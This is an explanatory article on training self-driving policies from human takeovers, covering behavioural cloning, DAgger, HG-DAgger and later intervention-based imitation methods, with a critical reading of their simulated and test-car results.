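# Training self-driving policies from human takeovers: HG-DAgger and the driving studies that followed

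## What it means to train a driving policy from takeovers

In takeover training, a human watches a partly trained driving program, takes the controls when it errs, and gives them back once the car is safe again. Engineers then train the program further on what the human did. Researchers call the program a *policy*, a learned function that maps what the vehicle observes, such as camera images or distances to other cars, to steering and speed commands or to a planned path. A policy still in training is the *novice*, and the human whose control inputs become its training data is the *expert driver*. A *takeover* is any period when a human, or a program standing in for one, controls the vehicle in place of the policy.

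Training a driving policy from takeovers is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from demonstrations instead of from an explicit score. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, tried it on a simulated road and in a test car. Later groups trained policies alongside a human copilot in simulators, and Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used takeovers logged by production vehicles to retrain the model already running in them.

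Recordings of ordinary driving are much easier to collect than recordings of a policy going wrong, so why wait for the mistakes?

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to imitate a driver is *behavioural cloning*. An expert drives, the vehicle records pairs of observation and action, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation, for instance by minimising the squared difference between its steering angle and the driver's. The network never drives during training. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) names two well-known examples, ALVINN and NVIDIA's PilotNet, which both map camera images directly to steering.

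Suppose an expert records some hours of motorway driving, nearly all of it close to the centre of the lane. A network trained on this data then drives at 25 metres per second with its heading half a degree off, so the car drifts sideways by about 22 centimetres every second. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, and at that rate it reaches the line in about four seconds. A human would correct the drift almost at once, so the recordings contain few views of the road from 60 centimetres to the right of centre, and few examples of steering back from there. In that position the network has to extrapolate, and if its output is slightly wrong again, the car moves on to views even less like the training data.

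The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term *covariate shift* for the mismatch between a policy's training data and the data it encounters in use. Good experts make this mismatch worse; Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a good driver reaches a smaller set of states than other drivers by avoiding those that lead to crashes. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had the same problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* when they taught a small drone to fly between trees. Their pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller flew closer to trees than the pilot ever had, and the data had no examples of the hard turn it then needed.

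*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a standard bound on how much a cloned policy's errors can compound. If the policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and errors do not affect later states, it makes about Tε mistakes over T steps. But a first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case every step after it goes wrong too, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 steps (ten seconds, at ten decisions a second), the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

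This is a worst case, and theorists dispute the common reading of it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning with a logarithmic loss can reduce the growth to linear in T if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and the network can represent the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results require a kind of accuracy no learner can attain when actions are continuous, as steering is. They construct control problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic imitator grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the system damps small disturbances. The ways they give to avoid this growth include policies that commit to several actions at a time and expert data that is sufficiently spread out.

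So we can't tell from the mathematics alone how badly a cloned car will drive. Tests of driving models are more direct evidence. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo, a widely used camera-based model trained on recorded expert driving. The test was *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy's own actions determined what it observed next. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of the model's failed routes. Moments within two seconds of a collision were also far more common in the test than in the training data. It is reasonable to infer that compounding error caused the crashes, though these results don't prove it.

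PilotNet's designers partly addressed this problem by adding artificially shifted and rotated camera views to the training set to teach recovery. These views cover a car that is 60 centimetres off centre, but it is harder to see how they would cover another driver's reaction to a late lane change. For such cases, somebody has to collect data from the states that the novice policy reaches.

### DAgger, and why it suits a human badly

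DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for collecting that data. It runs as follows.

1. The expert drives, and a first novice learns from the recording by behavioural cloning.
2. The novice and the expert drive together. At each time step the expert's action reaches the vehicle with probability β, and the novice's with probability 1 − β.
3. For every state the vehicle visits, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken, whichever action the vehicle actually carried out.
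4. These new labels join all the earlier data, and a new novice trains on the whole set. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually with a smaller β each time, and the best policy on a validation test is the result.

The proof requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero, so that the data increasingly reflects the novice's own driving. A common schedule multiplies β by a constant below one each round. The simplest schedule, which often worked best, has the expert drive the whole first round and the novice drive all later rounds.

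Under these conditions the extra cost grows as uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error on the states collected along the way and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can undo a bad steering command within a few seconds, u is small and the gain over cloning is large. But u can be as large as T when a single bad command is fatal, and the guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

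One experiment used a human expert in a kart-racing game and measured how many times per lap the kart fell off a track floating in space. More laps of expert driving didn't improve the cloned policy, since the laps were nearly identical and none included recoveries it could learn from. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 data points per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

Step 3 is hard for the human because, with β at zero, turning the wheel has no effect on the vehicle. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem with their drone pilot, who could easily tell left from right but, without seeing the drone respond, could not judge how far to turn and often turned too much. He also had to react to whatever the drone did instead of following his own plan, which delayed his labels. To help him, the researchers drew a line on the video showing where his command would have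 sent the drone, and let him label recordings at a third of normal speed. For safety, they also let him take over or force a landing, so even this early experiment with DAgger on a real machine included takeovers.

Raising β gives the human some real control, but only in short stretches. At ten steps a second and β at one half, control changes hands five times a second on average. Kelly and colleagues argue that a human experiences this as lag in the controls and adapts to it. They point to aviation, where pilots who sense that they have lost authority over an aircraft tend to overcorrect. The person may also be sitting in the car while an unfinished policy partly drives it. A β near one removes most of these problems but also most of DAgger's benefit, since at β = 1 DAgger is just behavioural cloning. Nobody knows in advance which β is a good compromise for a given task, or whether there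 is one, and searching for it in a real car is slow and risky.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea of how much poor labels matter. Ten people each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by steering it and once by labelling its own attempts afterwards. After 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on after-the-fact labels 40%. This was a tabletop pilot study, so the figures don't carry over to cars. The result only partly supports takeover training. It favours giving the human real control, but the better method was plain demonstration, with no data from the novice's mistakes. In the same group's simulations, DAgger's advantage vanished once the learner was flexible enough to represent the expert.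 In Zhang and Cho's racing simulator, however, a deep network trained by cloning alone kept failing no matter how many examples it got.

### The gating function: who drives at each moment

Every method of this kind needs a rule that determines, at each moment, whether the expert's action or the novice's reaches the vehicle. This rule is the *gating function*. Write g = 1 when the expert drives and g = 0 when the novice does; the vehicle then carries out

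action = g × (expert's action) + (1 − g) × (novice's action).

DAgger's gate gives control to the expert with probability β and to the novice with probability 1 − β, regardless of the situation, so a novice about to steer into a wall may still keep control.

SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method, replaces the coin flip with a second network, the safety policy. It uses the camera image and the novice's internal signals to predict whether the novice's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only those states go into the training set. The main advantage when expert time is scarce is that the prediction doesn't require asking the expert. In these experiments, the expert was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated road. After three rounds, which added 70,000 selected examples to the initial set, the novice drove the test tracks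 without failing.

A steering difference that is harmless on an empty road can be fatal beside a wall, so any single threshold for that difference is too strict in some places and too lax in others. To address this, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several networks on the same data and use the spread of their outputs to measure the novice's uncertainty. The novice drives only if its average action is close to the expert's *and* its uncertainty is low. They use uncertainty as a proxy for danger because they assume that experts rarely go near failure, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be risky. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, not on cars. The method is also hard to use with human experts because the comparison needs the expert's action at the moment of decision. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the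 expert as supplying an action at every time step, so a human would again have to steer even when the steering has no effect.

Automatic gates have another drawback with people, because the program decides when the human must suddenly start driving. Kelly and colleagues object to this in an earlier method that let the novice request help whenever its confidence dropped.

With a *human gate*, the human alone decides when to take control and when to return it, and drives without interruption in between. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) uses this arrangement. The human can act on things the policy has no input for, and the labels come from normal driving with normal feedback. However, the human must stay attentive the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a human cannot recognise danger and react to it quickly.

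### Expert driver and safety driver

"The human in the car" can refer to either of two roles. The *expert driver* produces the training data. The *safety driver* sits in the vehicle to prevent accidents and need not produce any data. In the HG-DAgger test car, a safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout, while a separate expert, who could see the simulated obstacles, drove with an auxiliary wheel and pedals. On the production vehicles that Ren and colleagues studied, drivers or safety testers supervised the system, and their safety interventions were also the training data. A simulator needs no safety driver, and the expert there is often a program.

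The meaning of a takeover depends on whether the expert driver is also responsible for safety. An expert who knows that someone else is guarding the car can let a mistake develop and then demonstrate a recovery. An expert who does both jobs has good reason to take over early, perhaps before the policy has made any mistake.

### What a takeover log holds

A full log of a takeover contains the observation, the action the policy proposed, the action the human took, and the times when the human took over and returned control. Imitation needs only the observation and the human's action. If the log also includes the proposed action, a training method can use it to teach the policy that its choice was worse than the human's. The timing lets the method include the seconds before the takeover, when the error presumably began. The vehicles in Ren and colleagues' study save sensor data, the model's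 outputs and the human correction for the 30 seconds before and after each takeover.

Even the moment of takeover needs a definition. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeover clips from cars with driver-assistance systems to study drivers, not to train a policy. In 65.6% of the analysed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. If a log records only "system on" and "system off", the driver's first reaction in these cases is attributed to the system.

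A log also doesn't record why the human acted. Wang and Zhou removed clips in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, along with unclear cases, which left only 6,206 for analysis. A policy built to handle turns and traffic lights should give drivers fewer such reasons to intervene, but Ren and colleagues report that drivers also sometimes take over when the model's plan is fine, and sometimes take over too late.

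### Three questions for any study

A policy's crash rate should be measured while it drives alone, because an expert's help can hide its faults. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, a policy trained only by cloning failed on its own but drove perfectly when the safety policy could call in the expert program. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

A driving policy can be judged by how often the human has to intervene. In the drone's indoor trials, the pilot no longer needed to intervene after three rounds of training, which is an unusually clear result. The number of takeovers usually also depends on how cautious the human is, so it can fall because the policy improved or because the human became less cautious.

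Both studies used simulation in their tests. The HG-DAgger test car was real, but the cars it had to avoid were simulated. Ren and colleagues trained on takeovers from real roads, then ran their closed-loop tests in computer reconstructions of real scenes.

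## Collecting takeovers in a test car: the HG-DAgger experiments

HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's outer loop but lets the human expert decide when to take over, rather than switching control at random. Only the expert's driving produces labels. Kelly and colleagues expected people to give better labels when they had uninterrupted control of the car for a while. The evidence comes from simulated trials and roughly a kilometre of driving per method in a real car.

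### The algorithm

Kelly and colleagues use the term *permitted set*, P, for the states that the human judges safe enough for the novice to keep driving. Menda and colleagues also use the term in EnsembleDAgger, for the states in which their automatic rule lets the novice act. In HG-DAgger nobody specifies P explicitly, but a state is outside P if the human takes over there.

The gating function g is 1 outside P and 0 inside it. The human acts on the full state of the car and the road, while the novice acts only on its own observation. Each stored label pairs the novice's observation with the human's action, so if the human brakes for something missing from that observation, the novice gets an example of braking for no apparent reason.

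The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. As in DAgger, training starts with a cloned novice.
2. The novice drives until the human sees it entering an unsafe state.
3. The human takes over and brings the car back to a safe state. At every time step of this recovery, the system stores the novice's observation and the human's action. At the moment of takeover it also stores a measure of the novice's uncertainty, called *doubt*.
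4. The human returns control and the labels stop. Steps 2 to 4 repeat over several drives.
5. A new novice trains on all the labels so far, and the next round, or *epoch*, begins at step 2.

HG-DAgger collects labels only during takeovers, whereas DAgger also collects them at the many steps where the novice is doing fine. Kelly and colleagues expect the cloning labels to show the normal path and the takeover labels to show how to get back to it. They don't prove an error bound like DAgger's, which relies on labels from all the states the vehicle visits.

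The labels also start only when the human takes over. If the novice drifts to the right for two seconds before the human grabs the wheel, the data will contain a good example of steering back but no labels for those two seconds. Retraining should make the novice better at recovering, but it may not fix the fault that caused the drift.

### A safety threshold from the human's takeovers

As in EnsembleDAgger, the novice is a set of networks, and each proposes a steering angle and a speed. Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of the proposals for each of the two outputs and combine them:

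doubt = √(variance of steering² + variance of speed²).

With the outputs on a common scale, variances of 0.03 in steering and 0.04 in speed give a doubt of 0.05. Networks trained on the same examples tend to produce similar outputs near those examples and different outputs far from them, so high doubt should indicate an unfamiliar situation.

Menda and colleagues checked this idea on their simulated pendulum. They compared a rule based on doubt with a rule based on the difference between the novice's action and the expert's, adjusting both to let the novice act in the same share of states. The doubt rule let the novice act in states close to the training data, while the other rule let it act in scattered states, including some where it agreed with the expert by chance. But EnsembleDAgger leaves the user to choose the doubt threshold. Confidence-Based Autonomy, an earlier method, sets its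 threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring points in the data, which Kelly and colleagues call ad hoc.

HG-DAgger instead sets the threshold from the human's takeovers. The system logs the novice's doubt at every takeover, and the threshold, τ, is the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, τ would be the mean of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues use the last quarter because the novices from later epochs most resemble the finished policy, and a smaller share would leave too few takeovers to average. The states with doubt at or below τ form an estimate of the permitted set.

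Since τ is a mean, some of the takeovers used to calculate it happened at doubt below τ, unless all the values were identical. The situations classed as safe therefore include some in which the human felt the need to step in. If doubt rises as a situation gets worse, τ will also be lower for a cautious person who takes over early than for someone who waits.

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold after training to predict where the policy would do badly. It didn't trigger takeovers during training, and the final policy drove without it. They suggested that a future system could hand over to a more conservative controller whenever doubt gets too high.

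### The driving task and the training schedule

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road without leaving it. The cars stood 30 metres apart, give or take 5 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. Each lane was 3 metres wide, and each car was 4 metres long and 1.5 metres wide.

The novice received seven numbers instead of a camera image: the car's distance from the median, its orientation, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It used these to produce a steering angle and a speed. This made the task much easier than ordinary driving, because the novice never had to recognise a car or find the edge of the road.

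Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and with plain cloning. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then trained for five more epochs, each adding up to 2,000 labels. The cloning baseline also received extra expert data, so each method ended with about 20,000 labels. HG-DAgger used slightly fewer because, in its last epoch, the novice got into trouble too rarely for the human to supply all 2,000.

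For DAgger, the probability β that the expert's action reaches the car started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each epoch, giving values of about 0.85, 0.72, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.44 over the five epochs. Even in the last epoch, the expert's commands reached the car at about 44% of the steps. The experiment did not include the simplest schedule, in which the novice does all the driving after the first round.

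HG-DAgger takes more driving than DAgger to collect the same number of labels. DAgger gets 2,000 labels from 2,000 time steps. If the human in HG-DAgger drives a fifth of the time, 2,000 labels take 10,000 steps, and somebody has to watch the road for all of them. Comparing the methods per label therefore makes HG-DAgger look better than comparing them per hour in the car would. We can't convert one measure into the other, because Kelly and colleagues tabulate neither the number of takeovers nor the share of time under human control. Their only evidence on takeover frequency is the remark about the last epoch, so we don't know how much human driving HG-DAgger needed or how quickly that need fell. HG-DAgger later served as a baseline for copilot training in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

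### Results in simulation

The simulated trials used a "bicycle model", a simplified model of the car's motion that treats each pair of wheels as one, with dimensions taken from the real test vehicle. After each epoch, the novice drove the same eight randomly chosen obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues counted collisions and road departures per metre. They counted a departure only when the car's centre of mass left the road, so a car 1.5 metres wide could hang about 75 centimetres over the edge before this happened.

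HG-DAgger's rates fell faster than those of the other two methods and stayed more stable. DAgger improved at first but became unstable in the later epochs. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this happened because DAgger gives the expert less control as β falls, and the expert experiences this as lag and gives worse labels.

The schedule fits this explanation. If a coin toss decides who drives at each step, the probability that control switches from one step to the next is 2β(1 − β). That probability nearly doubles, from about 26% in the first epoch to 49% to 50% in the last two. But Kelly and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the labels. With only eight test layouts, ordinary variation between retrained networks could also produce an uneven curve.

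The researchers then tested whether doubt predicts danger for the trained novice by starting it in states inside and outside the estimated permitted set. It had 0.607 collisions and 0.607 road departures per kilometre when it started inside the set. When it started outside, it had 7.533 collisions and 12.092 departures per kilometre, about 12 and 20 times as many. Those departures also lasted longer, averaging 3.7 seconds compared with 1.6.

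These differences are large, but we don't have the event counts behind the rates, so we can't put a margin of error on either ratio. To keep the comparison fair, both groups were limited to a range of starting conditions: speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second, headings within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and positions up to 6 metres to either side of the median. Taken literally, the range of positions is 12 metres wide on a 6-metre road, so some starts would already have been off the road. The networks had probably seen few such positions in training, and if most of them fell in the high-doubt group, they account for part of the gap. High doubt would still have been a correct warning in those states, but some of them would have been easy to identify without it.

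Kelly and colleagues also tested the value of τ separately. They divided the area in 40 random obstacle layouts into small cells, classified each cell as safe or dangerous by comparing its doubt with τ, and checked the result against the actual free and occupied space. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. Raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous. This is good evidence that the takeovers contained useful information about risk. The sensitivity is also a reason for caution, since a different human could easily shift τ by a small factor. Kelly and colleagues also point out that free space is only a stand-in for safety, because a car can be in free space and already be unable to avoid a crash.

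### The test car

The vehicle was an MG-GS supplied by the car maker SAIC, and an SAIC subsidiary helped fund the research. The car had lidar and a precise positioning system. It drove in a real test area, but the road and the obstacle cars were simulated. While a safety driver monitored, the expert took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button.

The car's motion was real, as were any delays and errors in its steering and positioning. Hitting an obstacle had no physical consequences, so the researchers could test collisions. This kind of real-vehicle evidence mainly shows that a policy can control a physical car.

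The policies drove a fixed set of five random obstacle layouts. Testing had to stop whenever pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. The results below cover the first 5,000 samples for each method. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

| Method | Collisions | Collisions per km | Road departures | Departures per km | Steering distance from human | Implied distance driven |
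|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0.973 | 6 | 5.837 | 0.1173 | 1.03 km |
| DAgger | 1 | 1.020 | 1 | 1.020 | 0.1057 | 0.98 km |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 | not calculable |

The table's steering column gives the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares how often the policy and the human used each steering angle, and zero means the distributions are identical. Kelly and colleagues report that HG-DAgger's steering distribution was 21.1% closer to the human's than DAgger's was. On the usual definition, the distance is minus the natural logarithm of the overlap between the distributions, so the three values correspond to overlaps of about 89%, 90% and 92%, which makes the advantage look smaller. The measure also doesn't account for when the policy used each angle, so a policy could match the human's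 overall mix of left and right turns and still make them in the wrong places.

### How much a kilometre of driving can show

Dividing each count by its rate gives the distances in the last column. HG-DAgger's counts and rates are zero, so its distance can't be calculated this way, but 5,000 samples at a similar speed would also cover about a kilometre. With obstacles 30 metres apart, the car would pass about 33 stationary cars over that distance. If it drove at 4 to 5 metres per second, the starting speed in the simulations, each method's test lasted about four minutes.

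If the HG-DAgger policy's true collision rate is λ per kilometre and collisions happen independently, the probability of seeing none in one kilometre is e^(−λ), which drops to about 5% when λ reaches 3. The collision-free result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre. The two methods that HG-DAgger appeared to beat each had an observed rate of about one, so the test can't rule out that HG-DAgger collides more often than they do.

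The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a self-driving car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Testing HG-DAgger would take far less driving because collisions were so common. Three kilometres without a collision would have put the upper limit on its collision rate at the level of its rivals' observed rates. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or about 96 kilometres of driving at one collision per kilometre. Such a test is feasible, but about a hundred times longer than the one that took place.

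The road departures are more informative, at least for comparing HG-DAgger with cloning. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, describe a standard test for comparing two failure rates, which they apply to machines in Microsoft's cloud. If two systems have the same true rate and run for equally long, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. Cloning had six departures and HG-DAgger had none. Under those conditions, the probability that all six would come from cloning is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

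That would be fairly strong evidence if the six departures were independent, but they may not have been, because a car that swings back and forth across the edge of the road can leave it several times in a single incident. If the six departures came from three incidents of two each, the probability rises to 1 in 8, and if they all came from one incident, it rises to 1 in 2. Kelly and colleagues plot the cars' paths but don't say how many separate incidents there were.

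The results give almost no evidence that HG-DAgger is better than DAgger. This comparison matters most for HG-DAgger's main idea, that a human should decide when to drive. DAgger had one collision and one departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. If the two methods were equally safe, a single collision would be DAgger's half the time, and so would a single departure. DAgger had one departure to cloning's six, and by the same test a split at least that favourable to DAgger has a probability of about 1 in 16. If the departures show anything, it is that data from the novice's own mistakes helps, but they can't show that a human gate is a better way of getting this data than switching control at random.

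Kelly and colleagues write that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of the vehicle results, and that these mainly suggest HG-DAgger is a good candidate for further real-world tests. That caution seems right given the calculation above, which if anything casts more doubt on the comparison with DAgger. More driving with the same policies would only partly help, because training also involves chance. To compare the methods rather than three particular networks, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process several times.

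### A later test on model race cars

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared the same three methods, among others, on one-tenth-scale race cars. They trained all the policies in simulation for safety, then tested them on a physical track at 3 metres per second. The policies drove from lidar scans, and each imitation method had 20,000 expert labels.

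On the physical track, the cloned policy drove 6.44 metres, DAgger's 8.49 and HG-DAgger's 37.74, and none completed a lap. HG-DAgger's policy went more than four times as far as DAgger's, though Sun and colleagues give only one distance for each method and no measure of variation. The gap was much smaller on a new track in simulation, where HG-DAgger's policy drove 12.34 metres and DAgger's 8.90. When the expert used for training drove at its fastest setting, averaging 8.24 metres per second, none of the three methods produced a policy that could finish a lap.

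In this version of HG-DAgger, a path-following program replaced the human expert. It took over whenever its command differed from the novice's by more than 1 in speed or 0.1 in steering angle, a rule similar to SafeDAgger's.

Unlike a person, a program gives equally good labels when the car doesn't respond to its steering, so label quality can't explain HG-DAgger's advantage here, although improving human labels was Kelly and colleagues' reason for inventing the method. A likelier explanation is that takeovers kept the car on the track. A novice that crashes after a few metres keeps collecting labels from those same few metres unless an expert takes over and gets it to the next bend. The benchmark therefore supports taking over for a stretch and driving the car back to safety, but it doesn't test whether people are good at choosing when to take over.

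### What the method needs

HG-DAgger depends on a human who notices danger in time, as Kelly and colleagues concede, but their task made this fairly easy. At 5 metres per second, a driver has six seconds between obstacles 30 metres apart, and the car travels only 5 metres during a one-second reaction. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, it would travel 30 metres in that time. The obstacles also stood still, so the expert never had to predict another driver's next move.

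Training starts with cloning because the novice must be reasonably competent before the first takeover. An untrained network would steer the car into situations that no half-trained policy would reach, and the human would spend the session demonstrating recoveries that the final policy would not need. The 10,000 cloning labels made up about half of all the data in the experiment.

Finally, the expert needs one clear way to take control and one clear way to return it. The algorithm stores every time step of human driving as a correct example and leaves out the novice's driving. If the system registers a takeover late, it loses the first part of the correction, which is often the most important part. If it registers the return late, it records the moments after the human has let go as expert driving. The auxiliary wheel and the button let the expert in the test car mark both moments deliberately.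 Takeover logs from ordinary cars, where drivers often act before the system disengages, need more work before their labels are as accurate.

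## Turning takeovers into training targets: later imitation methods

In a hypothetical HG-DAgger session, a novice policy drives for an hour at ten decisions a second, and a human takes over 40 times for five seconds each. The log holds 36,000 steps of novice driving and 2,000 of human driving, but HG-DAgger adds only the 2,000 human steps to its training data.

Suppose the car drifts out of its lane for two seconds before each takeover. The log then contains 800 steps showing how the novice got into trouble, and can also include the actions the human rejected by taking over. During the other 35,200 novice steps, the human watched without intervening, presumably because the driving was acceptable. Later imitation methods try to learn from this discarded data, which requires guessing what the human thought of the driving.

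### Giving takeovers more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that discarding the steps the novice controlled makes retraining unstable, because the new novice can change its behaviour where the old one did well and make mistakes that nobody has corrected yet. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps the new policy close to the old one by training on the novice's steps too, with the novice's own actions as targets. It gives the human's steps extra weight so that the corrections can still change the policy.

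The weight of each takeover step is the number of novice steps divided by the number of takeover steps. In the invented session this is 36,000 / 2,000 = 18, so each takeover step counts 18 times and the two sets have equal total weight. Training then minimises

average squared error on takeover steps + average squared error on novice steps.

The program draws half of every training batch from each set. A batch of 256 examples would contain 128 takeover steps, compared with about 13 if the program drew from the whole log at random.

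With this rule, nobody has to tune the weight, but the weight increases as takeovers become rarer. With 500 takeover steps and the same 36,000 novice steps, each takeover step would count 72 times, and so would any mistake the human made in it.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, which had to thread a rod through a ring or put a pod into a coffee machine. Operators watched the arm in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. After three rounds, the method's policy succeeded at threading 87.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 76.7% for a policy trained on full demonstrations with the same amount of human data. On the coffee task, with three operators, the success rates were 87.5%, 69.6% and 64.9%, respectively.

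The weighting seems to have produced the improvement. A version that kept the novice's steps but weighted every step equally reached only 74.7% on the threading task. The full method still reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee when it used data collected with HG-DAgger's policies, so better data can't explain most of the gain. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they somewhat overstate how well each method would perform in use.

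It isn't clear how much of this applies to driving. The method assumes that people take over at "bottlenecks", where only a precise sequence of actions works. Merging into a short gap is a bottleneck, but following an open road isn't, since many different actions will keep a car on the road, as Mandlekar and colleagues note. Later copilot studies provide more direct evidence because they tested both methods in the MetaDrive driving simulator.

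Intervention Weighted Regression also trains the policy to copy the 800 steps of drifting, which HG-DAgger leaves unlabelled. These wrong labels make up only about 1% of the total weight, but they may be the only examples of the road from those positions. A car trained this way could weave, repeatedly drifting towards the edge and correcting itself.

### Treating silence as approval

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed Expert Intervention Learning, which treats the seconds before a takeover as a mistake to avoid. The method assumes that the human leaves the car alone while they consider its driving good enough and takes over as soon as they don't, so it counts the absence of a takeover as approval.

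The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), gives a small example of how learning from takeovers alone can fail. In driving terms, a car can turn left or right at a first junction. Turning left leads to a second junction, where the human always takes over and turns left again. A policy that turns left at both junctions matches every recorded human action, so its imitation error is zero, yet every drive ends in a takeover. A policy that turns right at the first junction also has zero error but never leads to a takeover. Takeover data alone can't show that the second policy is better. The example leaves out the ordinary demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts with, which would probably show the human turning right at the first junction, so it proves only that the failure is possible.

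Expert Intervention Learning trains a function Q that scores each action in each situation. A high score means a bad action, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. Training uses a threshold, B, and three losses:

1. For driving that the human let pass, the loss is max(0, Q − B), which pushes the score below the threshold.
2. For the steps just before a takeover, the loss is max(0, B − Q), which pushes the score above it.
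3. For the human's own driving, the loss adds up max(0, Q of the human's action − Q of the alternative) over all the alternatives, which pushes the human's action to the lowest score.

Spencer and colleagues set B to zero. An approved step with a score of 0.4 then adds 0.4 to the first loss, and a step before a takeover with a score of −0.3 adds 0.3 to the second. If the human's action scores 0.2 and the alternatives score 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, the third loss is 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The total loss is the first two losses plus the third times a constant, which they set to one. Without the first two losses, the method is essentially HG-DAgger.

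The first two losses don't need any human steering. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to stay within "good enough" driving from emergency stops alone, which would be useful for test vehicles whose logs record only that somebody stopped the car. The guarantee is relative to the best policy the learner can represent, and it assumes that people intervene whenever the driving isn't good enough.

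They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale race car with lidar. At each step, the car chose from 64 short paths, scoring each by whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to an obstacle and how far it was from the intended route. The learner only had to find weights for these four properties and a constant, which helps explain why it learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human driving. Because the car planned 15 steps ahead, the method marked as bad the last 15 steps before each takeover, or about 3 metres of driving.

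The table shows the results for a sharp right turn with the physical car and a human expert. Jerkiness is based on how fast the steering angle changed.

| Method | Human samples until collision-free | Total samples until collision-free | Jerkiness of final policy | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
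| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

In the physical test, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much total driving as Expert Intervention Learning, but its final policy was about 60% jerkier. Spencer and colleagues attribute the jerkiness to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of sharp recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from the smooth stretches where the human did not intervene. In simulation, it needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger, the reverse of the physical result. The physical test covered a single corner, with one result per method and no measure of variation.

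The method depends on the human taking over at about the same level of danger each time, which the human in this test had practised. In simulation, learning was slower when the expert took over at the slightest fault or waited too long. In a separate test, Spencer and colleagues used a racing game in which the expert program often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. There, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first and then stopped.

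### When the human takes over late

A human may also not take over because they are distracted or waiting to see if the car will recover by itself. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied this in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, with human experts in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. They raised the speed limit and added vehicles to make the driving harder.

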